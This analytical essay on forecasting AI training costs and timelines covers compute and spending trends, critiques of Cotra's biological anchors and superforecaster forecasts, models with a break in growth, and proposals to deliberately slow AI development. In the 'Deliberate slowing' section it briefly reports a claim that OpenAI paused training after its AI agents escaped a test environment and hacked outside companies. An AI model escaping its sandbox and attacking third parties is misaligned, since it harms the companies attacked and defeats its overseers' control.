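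On this path, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. A one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by only two years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, if the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months in 2028, a milestone then five doublings away is delayed by almost three years, and one ten doublings away by almost six. If the elasticity falls as models grow, as the levelling off would suggest, the delay for the one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

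Newer figures do not show whether the slowdown will happen. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, and so expects computing capacity to grow about fourfold for another year. But OpenAI's projection also includes fast growth until 2028, so strong growth in 2026 fits both the projection and the old trend. The better reason to expect a slowdown is that three more years of fourfold growth would require trillions of dollars.

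The main objection is that compute may not be the only cause of progress. Two quantities that both grew exponentially for seven years will look proportional even if neither depends much on the other, and the number of researchers grew over the same period. The test on Llama and Qwen supports the claim that more training compute lengthens the time horizon, but it holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show that experimental compute improves them.

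Whitfill and colleagues examined this by adding research staff to their equation. They used an estimate for OpenAI in which labour has about two thirds of the weight in research, λ ÷ β is 0.95 and staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still affects the horizon directly and staff numbers grow slowly.

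The result could be very different if AI systems did the research, because AI labour can grow much faster than a company can hire. The authors acknowledge that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more chips. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, by contrast, software accounts for the majority of progress. METR's simplified model assumes that compute growth slows sharply from 2030, yet its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032.

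Extending the same equation shows that the labour growth needed to offset slower compute growth depends heavily on the weight of labour. Suppose compute growth falls from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which is half as many orders of magnitude. To keep the time horizon growing at the old rate, effective research labour would have to grow about 5.4-fold a year if labour has two thirds of the weight. If its weight is one quarter, which is within METR's range, labour would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year. AI agents might sustain fivefold annual growth for several years, but hundredfold growth seems impossible to sustain for long, especially since the agents run on chips that the lab has to buy or rent.

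## Checking earlier spending forecasts against what happened

Several forecasts of the cost of the largest training run have reached their target dates. The table compares five of them with the most expensive run by each date in Epoch AI's cost data, which is in 2023 dollars. The superforecasters in the third row are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions.

| Forecast | Predicted cost | Most expensive known run | Predicted ÷ known |
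|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), by the end of 2020 | $20 million | OpenAI Five, $4 million | 5 |
| Cotra (2020), by the end of 2021 | $80 million | OpenAI Five and Megatron-Turing NLG, $4 million each | 20 |
| Superforecasters (2022), by the end of 2024 | $35 million | Llama 3.1-405B, $50 million | 0.7 |
| Cottier (2023), for 2025 | $380 million | Grok 4, $500 million | 0.8 |
| Cotra (2020), for 2025 | $1 billion | Grok 4, $500 million | 2 |

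The known costs are rough. Epoch AI gives no error range and rounds most of them to one digit. It estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million, while a forecaster Hadshar quotes used $4.6 million and *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) suggests $5 million to $12 million. If GPT-3 cost $12 million, Cotra's forecast for 2020 was less than double the actual cost. If Grok 4 cost twice Epoch AI's estimate, her forecast for 2025 was exactly right and Cottier's was too low by a factor of 2.6.

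Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because Cotra's forecast covered all completed runs, including ones that developers never release. She guessed that the largest secret run in 2020 was two to eight times the size of the largest published one. The cost data also omits GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early in 2025. Epoch AI elsewhere counted that run as 2024 spending and estimated its cost at about $0.4 billion at rental prices. If OpenAI finished the run by the end of 2024, the superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of 11 instead of 1.4.

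Cotra's forecast for 2025 was closer than her earlier ones because rapid growth in spending began later than she expected but was then faster. She expected the cost of the largest run to rise 12.5-fold between the end of 2021 and 2025, but the known record rose 125-fold. Most of that rise came from one jump, from $50 million in July 2024 to $500 million for Grok 4 a year later. Cottier's extrapolation of the historical trend implied about $55 million at the start of 2025, very close to the record at the time, but only about $100 million by July, a fifth of Grok 4's cost. When the record jumps this much, a forecast can look accurate or inaccurate depending on when it is checked.

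Her forecast of the compute in the largest run was more accurate than her forecast of its cost. In her spreadsheet, $1 billion bought 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. Her budget was about twice too high and her compute per dollar was two and a half times too low, so the errors almost cancelled.

### Arguments that growth would soon stop

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long developers could pay for the growth in compute that OpenAI had reported that year, a doubling about every three and a half months. According to the summary in *On AI and Compute*, Carey argued that the compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest runs, so companies were paying for most of the growth with bigger budgets. Even companies the size of Google and Amazon, in this argument,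 could not keep increasing their budgets that fast for long. By these figures, spending on the largest run would have had to grow about sixfold to ninefold a year to sustain the trend.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* argues the opposite. Companies used most of their chips to run finished models and could move some of them to training, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so absolute limits were far away. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

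*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that compute use could not keep growing at its recent rate for much longer. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. The report first assumed that the price of compute would stay constant. It then estimated that falling prices would keep the trend affordable for only a few months longer, and added that prices might even rise, since buyers were already paying two to three times the retail price for GPUs.

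A rough calculation supports them. If a run cost $5 million in May 2020 and the cost doubled every 3.4 months, a single run would have cost $233 billion, or 1% of American GDP, by late 2024. If compute prices halved every two and a half years, a run would have reached that cost about seven months later.

*AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* shows that compute in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Continuing the earlier trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, which would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Google's parent company had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, so it could have paid for such a run but chose not to.

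Carey, and Lohn and Musser, were right that the 2018 growth rate could not last. The mistaken premise was that labs would keep up that rate until they ran out of money. Instead, growth paused and then resumed at about threefold a year. At that rate, a cost of $5 million takes almost ten years to reach $233 billion, which moves the date from late 2024 to early 2030. Budgets also grew, and six companies now invest about $1 trillion a year, as much as OpenAI's figure for global hardware spending in 2018. Showing that tenfold growth is unaffordable is therefore little help in predicting how long threefold growth can continue.

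### The superforecasters' low forecast

The argument from affordability influenced the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biosecurity and other existential risks. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

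About 30 superforecasters forecast how much the largest AI experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. From their medians for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar inferred that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years, or grow about 9% a year. She compared this with Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years.

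At that rate, the cost would grow from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4's cost passed that level in 2025. The high end of the superforecasters' ranges implies only about $1 billion in 2050.

Teams with low forecasts pointed out that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. One team cited the AI Impacts analysis and calculated that the 2018 trend would lead to a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' total budgets. Others noted that technology companies were cutting costs, that cheaper chips and better algorithms could offset the cost of larger models, and that developers were running short of text to train on. Some expected AI systems to become modular, which would keep each experiment small even if total spending grew. One suggestion was that companies had been spending for status and would soon stop.

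Those who forecast higher spending expected AI to earn more money as it improved, which would pay for larger experiments. They also mentioned competition between rich companies and a possible national or international project. Cotra expected $1 billion by 2025 for similar reasons. She thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run, even if it produced only promising research or modest value. Her forecast required spending to double about every six months, which she considered consistent with the recent pace and the resources of companies such as Google.

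The public data did show the plateau that the low forecasters described. OpenAI Five cost $4 million in 2019, and no model in Epoch AI's table cost more until GPT-3.5 in November 2022, at $5 million. The forecasters mistakenly extended this pause of about three years to 2050. They also could not know that OpenAI was training GPT-4 in 2022, at a cost of about $40 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by that July Hadshar had written that the forecast for 2024 was wrong.

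Hadshar then put the superforecasters' answers on spending, compute prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept Cotra's training requirement. The spreadsheet calculates the probability that somebody can afford to train transformative AI by a given year.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
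| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Spending growth caused more of the 40-year difference than any other input. In 2050, the largest training run costs about $300 million on the superforecasters' path and several hundred billion dollars on Cotra's, a difference that lowers affordable compute by about three orders of magnitude. Compute prices that halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5 lower it by roughly one more order of magnitude by 2050. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, where they expected the compute needed for a fixed result to halve every 1.6 years. Their forecast was closer than Cotra's to the rate that researchers have measured since, though the question covered only image recognition.

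The superforecasters did not themselves forecast the date of 2090. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Hadshar doubts that the superforecasters would have accepted the model's assumptions, and notes that even their inputs allow very early dates if the training requirement is low enough.

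The same exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the training requirement from trends in language models, had a similar result. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs to 2065 with the superforecasters', and spending growth was again the largest cause. Epoch AI's range for that growth was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. Even Epoch AI's range turned out too low, since the slower of the published growth rates for frontier runs is 2.4-fold a year, an increase of 140%.

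The tournament's participants underestimated other kinds of AI progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 questions with known outcomes. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so the superforecasters were not sceptical of all new technology.

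Across all 38 questions, neither individual participants nor the median of their forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports extrapolation, but many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster extrapolating training costs in 2022 would also have had to choose between the flat trend of the previous three years and the steep trend of the previous decade.

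### Davidson's model with measured growth rates

In Davidson's model, AI's economic success raises spending. John Crox updated the model in 2025 with growth rates from Epoch AI. Effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year under the original settings, but the measured rate was about 12-fold, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms improving threefold. Using the measured rates moved the model's forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

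Crox's second change lowered the training requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. He assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and combining it with the measured growth rates moved it to late 2028.

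He then allowed for slower growth of compute and algorithms, because each developer would otherwise have to spend close to $1 trillion on data centres soon after 2030. His aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2026, his central one in 2027 or 2028, and his conservative one in 2035, with a mean of 2030.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the 2030 date as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but those numbers alone gave 2034. The shift from 2034 to 2030 depended on the lower requirement, which Crox himself called the more debatable change. It is hard to measure what share of research tasks an AI system can automate, and a forecaster who started from 0.25% instead of 2.5% would get a substantially later date.

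Crox found that raising the growth of world spending on chips after Davidson's wake-up point from 19% to 40% a year brought rapid automation forward by only about four months. His central scenario had developers training the leading models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, which already looks low compared with the $34.5 billion loan package for a little over a gigawatt of Anthropic's chips. Crox has since agreed that the data centres will probably cost more. He added that the scenario's training runs could still be affordable if each one took about 5% of a lab's compute budget instead of half, but that the lab's total costs would then be much higher than the scenario suggested.

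### How much of Cotra's error came from spending

In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of the biological anchors report, Alexander used Crox's comparison to explain why Cotra's date for transformative AI now looks about 20 years too late. He concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%. By his account, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in total, compared with a measured 10.7-fold.

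Alexander's figure of 3.6 for expected growth is probably too high. Cotra's growth rates after 2025 multiply to between 2.4 and 2.6, and Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical compute alone, so he may have repeated that number by mistake. If expected growth was 2.5-fold, actual growth was more than four times as high as expected, rather than three times.

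Alexander's main claim is right for the years up to 2025. Cotra's forecast of physical compute in the largest training run was only 0.1 OOM too low. Her rates of algorithmic progress add up to between 0.5 and 0.75 OOM over those five years, while threefold yearly progress adds up to 2.4 OOM. Almost all the error by 2025 therefore came from algorithms.

Cotra's spending forecast becomes a much larger problem after 2025, when she expected spending to grow only 1.4-fold a year. Published growth rates for spending on the largest training runs range from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing threefold to fourfold a year. If spending on the largest run continues to triple each year, her rate is too low by 0.33 orders of magnitude a year, almost the same as her error for algorithms. However, there is little evidence about spending on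 individual runs since Grok 4.

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much each error matters. It starts in 2025 with her $1 billion run and keeps her 1% spending ceiling and her rate of change in compute prices. The training requirement is the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. "Measured" means that algorithmic efficiency triples each year from 2020 and spending triples each year from 2025.

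| Algorithmic progress | Spending growth after 2025 | 10^32 FLOP affordable | 10^34 FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | Cotra's | 2037.1 | 2042.1 |
| Cotra's | measured | 2034.1 | 2041.9 |
| measured | Cotra's | 2029.0 | 2031.7 |
| measured | measured | 2027.8 | 2029.7 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress makes the forecast reach the higher compute requirement more than ten years earlier. Correcting spending growth hardly changes the date on its own, because spending hits the ceiling in 2030, but it brings the date forward by another two years once the algorithmic rate is also corrected. This supports Alexander's view that a better rate of algorithmic progress would have been enough to bring Cotra's forecast close to current ones.

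Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to two to three years for most anchors, because researchers can directly optimise performance on a narrow test but cannot do so for transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and Alexander argues that she took her rate from an easy one. So her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but even the unadjusted rate would have given only 1.1 of the 2.4 OOM by 2025.

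### Objections to the method

Some critics think that replacing one number would not fix the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI risk since the 2000s, had argued that comparisons with the brain were of little use for estimating how much compute AI would need, and that new methods would make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected transformative AI before 2050, because researchers would probably find better methods before then if existing ones were going to take that long. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but replies that deep learning has advanced along fairly predictable trends, without the kind of break Yudkowsky expected.

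Yudkowsky's defenders answer that such a break happened in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecasting model that measures progress by training compute could miss part of the improvement. Alexander considers the change too small to matter in a forecast that covers about twelve orders of magnitude. But it matters for spending forecasts, because labs pay for long reasoning every time someone uses one of these models, in addition to the cost of training.

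The anchors are also disputed. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model that works on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. He concedes that this may have been luck. Critics argue that if a method produces some absurd estimates, there is little reason to trust the ones in the middle. The accuracy of Cotra's spending forecast does not help settle this, because she estimated the training requirement separately and nobody has yet been able to test that estimate.

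David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific objection, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves that a machine would need about 2.5 orders of magnitude more computation than the brain for the same work, give or take one. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so it is unclear why the estimate should apply to 2020 algorithms in particular.

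Correcting Cotra's model for faster algorithmic progress makes it more important to know which year's algorithms its compute requirement assumes. If algorithms improve threefold a year, treating a requirement based on 2015 or 2025 algorithms as a requirement for 2020 makes it wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. At Cotra's slower rate, the same five-year mistake would make it wrong by only about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

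Two other critics had identified weaknesses in the inputs before the outcomes were known. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, because her result depended heavily on a few parameters she had hardly researched. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute, instead of ranges that could change over time. With those single values, the model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date typically forecast today.

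## Stating how uncertain the extrapolation is

A forecast of training costs can be wrong about the starting cost, the growth rate, the year in which fast growth ends, or the choice of model, such as the assumption that costs grow exponentially. Published uncertainty intervals usually cover only the growth rate. In forecasts of five years or more, the year in which fast growth ends is often the largest source of error.

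### What a confidence interval leaves out

In the 2023 Epoch AI study, Cottier calculated the 90% interval for the growth rate by randomly resampling the data 1,000 times. Each sample included some systems more than once and left out others, and Cottier fitted a line to the logarithm of the costs in each sample. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the slopes.

This interval shows how much the growth rate depends on which systems happen to be in the data. It assumes that costs grew along a straight line and will continue along it. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) explains that confidence intervals generally measure the uncertainty of a model's estimated parameters, assuming the model was right for the past and will remain right.

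The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the starting cost, although an error in that cost carries over to every forecast. Cottier thought such errors could be large. His best guess was that true costs were twice his estimates from actual hardware prices, with a 90% range of 0.4 to 10 times those estimates.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4's training run using rental rates and using amortised hardware costs, and got $490 million both times. The agreement is reassuring about prices, but both methods rely on the same figures for the amount of hardware and the length of the run. A lab may also have completed a larger run since then without publishing the details.

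Even the growth rate is less certain than its interval suggests, because it depends on the start date the researcher chooses for the data. Using average GPU prices, Cottier found growth of 0.44 OOM a year in data starting in September 2015, and 0.58 in data starting in late October 2017, after the last AlphaGo system. Over six years, this difference is a factor of seven. The newer growth rate of 3.5-fold a year is outside the 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9 that Cottier and colleagues reported in 2024.

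Intervals for the forecasts themselves also tend to be too narrow. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, describes a test of one common family of forecasting models on data the models had not seen. The 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of the actual values. The post attributes the shortfall to missing sources of uncertainty, including the choice of model and whether the process behind the past data will continue.

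### The year in which fast growth ends

A simple model of a slowdown has one growth rate before a break and a lower one after it:

future cost = starting cost × (fast growth)^(years before the break) × (slow growth)^(years after the break)

Suppose the largest training run costs $0.5 billion in 2026, and the cost grows by a factor of 1.2 each year after the break. The table shows what the largest run would cost in 2032.

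| Year of the break | Growth of 3.5× a year before it | Growth of 2.4× a year before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| 2029 | $37 billion | $12 billion |
| No break by 2032 | $919 billion | $96 billion |

At the faster growth rate, the break date changes the cost in 2032 by a factor of more than 200, because each year of delay in the break multiplies that cost by 2.9 (3.5 ÷ 1.2). The choice between the two growth rates becomes important only if fast growth lasts a long time. It changes the cost by a factor of three with a break in 2029, and by a factor of ten without a break.

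If spending has a ceiling of $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP, growth at the faster rate can't really continue without a break, because the cost would pass that ceiling in early 2031.

The starting cost scales every amount in the table equally. Grok 4 cost about $0.5 billion in July 2025, and the example assumes that the record had not risen by 2026. If the largest run had stayed on the 3.5-fold trend without anyone outside the lab knowing, it would have cost about $1.75 billion by July 2026. With a break in 2029, the 2032 run would then cost $130 billion instead of $37 billion.

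The forecast also depends on the growth rate after the break. If spending doubled every year after 2029 instead of growing 1.2-fold, the run in 2032 would cost $172 billion. The labs' finances point to growth closer to doubling in the first years after a slowdown, but growth is closer to 1.2-fold when chips and power are scarce. A forecaster who is unsure which to expect can run the model with both rates.

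### Replacing single values with distributions

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn objects that Cotra used single values where ranges were needed. The objection also applies to her spending forecast, because her template contains one starting cost, one doubling time and one ceiling.

In his own version of the model, Hobbhahn kept single values for compute prices and algorithmic progress and widened the resulting distribution by judgement. His personal forecast had a median of about 2041 and a 10th percentile of about 2028. In December 2023, he wrote that his median was now 2030 or earlier, close to his old 10th percentile, so widening the distribution had not kept him from setting the original median too late.

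Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. This is plausible, but only if the range for algorithmic progress had been wide enough to include the measured rate, which was much faster than Cotra's own range allowed.

Cottier did use distributions for his forecast of when a run would cost $233 billion. He first combined his growth rates for all systems and for large-scale systems, which gave 0.39 OOM a year. At that rate, a run would cost $200 billion by about 2035. He considered this less than 50% likely, so he reduced the rate to about 0.3. With a starting cost of $200 million in 2025, the date was 2036. He then gave more weight to Cotra's view, which lowered the rate to 0.2. With this rate and a higher starting cost, the date moved to 2040.

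Cottier's final 90% interval for the growth rate, 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year, is entirely below later measurements of 0.38 to 0.54. But he was estimating an average for the whole period until transformative AI, and he expected spending to grow faster than 0.3 OOM a year during some periods of two to five years. A model can represent that expectation with a break in the growth rate, but not with a single constant rate.

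Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) models the purchase price of the largest training cluster under median, conservative and aggressive scenarios. In the median scenario, the price grows about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030, then grows 20% a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing progress stops them from building one that costs more than $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation soon and pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030.

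Epoch AI compared these scenarios with forecasts by 13 of its staff, who each gave a median and a 10th and 90th percentile. It also added up the power that all the projected training runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI lowered the investment projected in both. Both checks are useful for any spending forecast, but the scenarios have no probabilities, which a timeline model requires.

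A forecaster can build a distribution in four steps:

1. Choose a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the growth rate before the break, for example 2.4-fold, 3.2-fold and fourfold a year.
2. Give each possible break year a probability.
3. Draw one growth rate and one break year at random, and calculate the cost of the largest run in 2032.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, sort the results and read off the percentiles.

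The next table uses illustrative probabilities, with 2028 as the most likely year for the break because the leading labs seem able to pay for fast growth until about the end of 2027. The other assumptions are still a cost of $0.5 billion in 2026 and 1.2-fold growth after the break.

| Year of the break | Probability | Cost in 2032 at 2.4× | Cost in 2032 at 3.2× | Cost in 2032 at 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
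| 2027 | 20% | $3 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2028 | 35% | $6 billion | $11 billion | $17 billion |
| 2029 | 20% | $12 billion | $28 billion | $55 billion |
| 2030 | 10% | $24 billion | $75 billion | $184 billion |
| 2031 | 5% | $48 billion | $201 billion | $614 billion |
| 2032 or later | 10% | $96 billion | $537 billion | $2 trillion |

There are so few combinations that random draws are unnecessary. Weighting the three growth rates at 30%, 40% and 30%, a common approximation for these percentiles, gives a median cost of $12 billion and an 80% interval of about $4 billion to $200 billion. That interval spans 1.7 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about two and a half years of recent progress in chips and algorithms.

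The break year accounts for most of the spread. With growth fixed at 3.2-fold, moving the break from its 10th percentile (2027) to its 90th (2031) multiplies the cost by 50. With the break fixed in 2028, moving the growth rate from its 10th to its 90th percentile multiplies the cost by 2.8. If the starting cost could also be off by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the other errors, the interval would widen only slightly, to about 1.8 orders of magnitude, because independent errors partly cancel.

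The average cost in this distribution is $120 billion, ten times the median. About half of that average comes from a 3% chance of a $2 trillion run. Capping the cost at $300 billion would reduce the average to about $53 billion without changing the median or either end of the 80% interval. Percentiles are therefore a better way to report the forecast than an average.

### Inputs that move together

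This calculation treats the growth rate and the break year as independent. A full timeline model also draws values for chip prices, algorithmic progress and the training requirement. If it draws each one independently, some draws will combine values that are unlikely to occur together, such as a collapse in funding and unusually fast algorithmic progress.

Faster AI progress tends to raise spending, as in Davidson's model. A low training requirement tends to do the same, because models become valuable after less spending. Transformative AI could then arrive earlier than sampling spending and the training requirement independently would suggest, because labs would need less compute and spend more on it.

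A funding contraction has the opposite effect, because it cuts experiments as well as training. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the rate of algorithmic progress adjusts to changes in compute growth with a half-life of some months, so a contraction would slow algorithmic progress fairly soon. They also think hiring could slow at the same time as compute growth, in which case a larger research staff would not make up for the lost experiments.

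*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason for the link. It argues that many new methods save a much larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. By its estimates, developers who kept scaling up saw efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models saw algorithms improve at a rate closer to that of hardware. If so, part of what looks like algorithmic progress would disappear without growth in training runs, even if researchers kept finding new methods.

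The effect of correlation is easy to calculate for two growth rates. If their standard deviations are a and b and their correlation is r, the standard deviation of their sum is

√(a² + b² + 2rab)

Suppose the standard deviation of the annual growth rate is 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) for spending and 0.10 OOM for algorithmic efficiency. If the two growth rates are independent, the standard deviation of effective compute after six years is 1.1 OOM. It rises to 1.3 OOM if their correlation is 0.5 and falls to 0.8 OOM if their correlation is −0.5.

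A negative correlation is possible because cheaper methods can reduce the need for compute. If a new method cuts the cost of a given result to a third, a lab that only wants that result can spend less. But lower costs also make new uses worthwhile. If customers then use twice as much AI, spending on compute falls by a third, and if they use four times as much, it rises by a third. Spending on training depends largely on competition, because a lab trying to stay ahead of its rivals has a reason to keep its budget and use the better method to train a more capable model.

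A forecaster can include these links by sampling a scenario before sampling the inputs. There might be one scenario with strong revenue, one close to the current trend and one with a funding contraction, each with its own probability and its own ranges for spending and research staff. The model can then calculate algorithmic progress from the compute available for experiments instead of drawing it separately. Assumptions set out as scenarios are also easier to criticise than a table of correlations.

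### Deliberate slowing

Fast growth could also end because companies or governments decide to slow AI development down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It does not ask for a slowdown yet. It argues that companies and countries may need the option, but that competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

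A security incident can also interrupt training at short notice. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines legislation with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The government could also block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei rejects a general stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable.

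Anthropic has already delayed one training run, according to a passage from the essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The project also estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation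 of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

A six-week delay has little effect on a spending forecast. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year and every later run is also six weeks late, the cost on any given date is about 13% lower than forecast. A break in the trend that slows growth to 1.2-fold a year makes the cost 66% lower than forecast after one year and 88% lower after two.

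A delayed lab may also be able to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab whose compute quadruples every year, whether or not it is training, and which normally uses half of that compute to make models more capable. After waiting a year, the lab could follow its original research path at the original speed with an eighth of its compute. This holds only if investors keep paying for new chips during the pause, which they might not do if they expected a long one.

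Limits on how labs use compute could have a much larger effect. Gan describes an example from the AI Futures Project in which a lab would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, a tenth of the share in Gan's scenario. This tenfold cut would cancel almost two years of growth at 3.5x per year. A forecaster who tracked only the lab's total compute spending would miss the cut, because the total need not fall.

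Slowing of this kind is most likely when AI is advancing quickly and alarming people, which is also when revenue would pay for the largest budgets. Including it in the forecast therefore mainly lowers the chance of very high spending on training. The evidence so far justifies some probability of a binding limit within the next few years, but the letter and Amodei's proposals do not yet restrict anyone's spending. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A simulation should treat a short pause and a lasting limit as separate scenarios, because spending can recover quickly after a pause.

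### Signs that should change the forecast

A forecaster can decide in advance which observations would lead them to predict an earlier break. The thresholds in this table are rough, and the first row starts from Grok 4's cost in July 2025.

| What to watch | On the current trend | Evidence of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest known run | about $6 billion by mid-2027 | still below $1 billion in mid-2027 |
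| Compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic | up 32% to 41% a quarter | up less than 20% a quarter for two quarters |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | up 2.5-fold a year | up less than 1.5-fold a year |
| Construction of the largest data centres | record size doubles every seven months | no larger sites started by late 2027 |
| Law | proposals only | a limit on training or research compute in force |

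The compute bills are the most useful early sign because they appear every quarter. The ranges correspond to the threefold and fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports for OpenAI and Anthropic. Growth of 20% a quarter is about twofold a year. The cost of the largest known run is weaker evidence because labs publish little about individual runs. Construction gives the longest warning because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

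Other observations would justify a later break. One is revenue that keeps tripling each year through 2027, which would make a third year of fast growth much easier to finance. Another is new contracts for 2028 to 2030 well above the roughly $120 billion a year that Anthropic already owes on average for that period.

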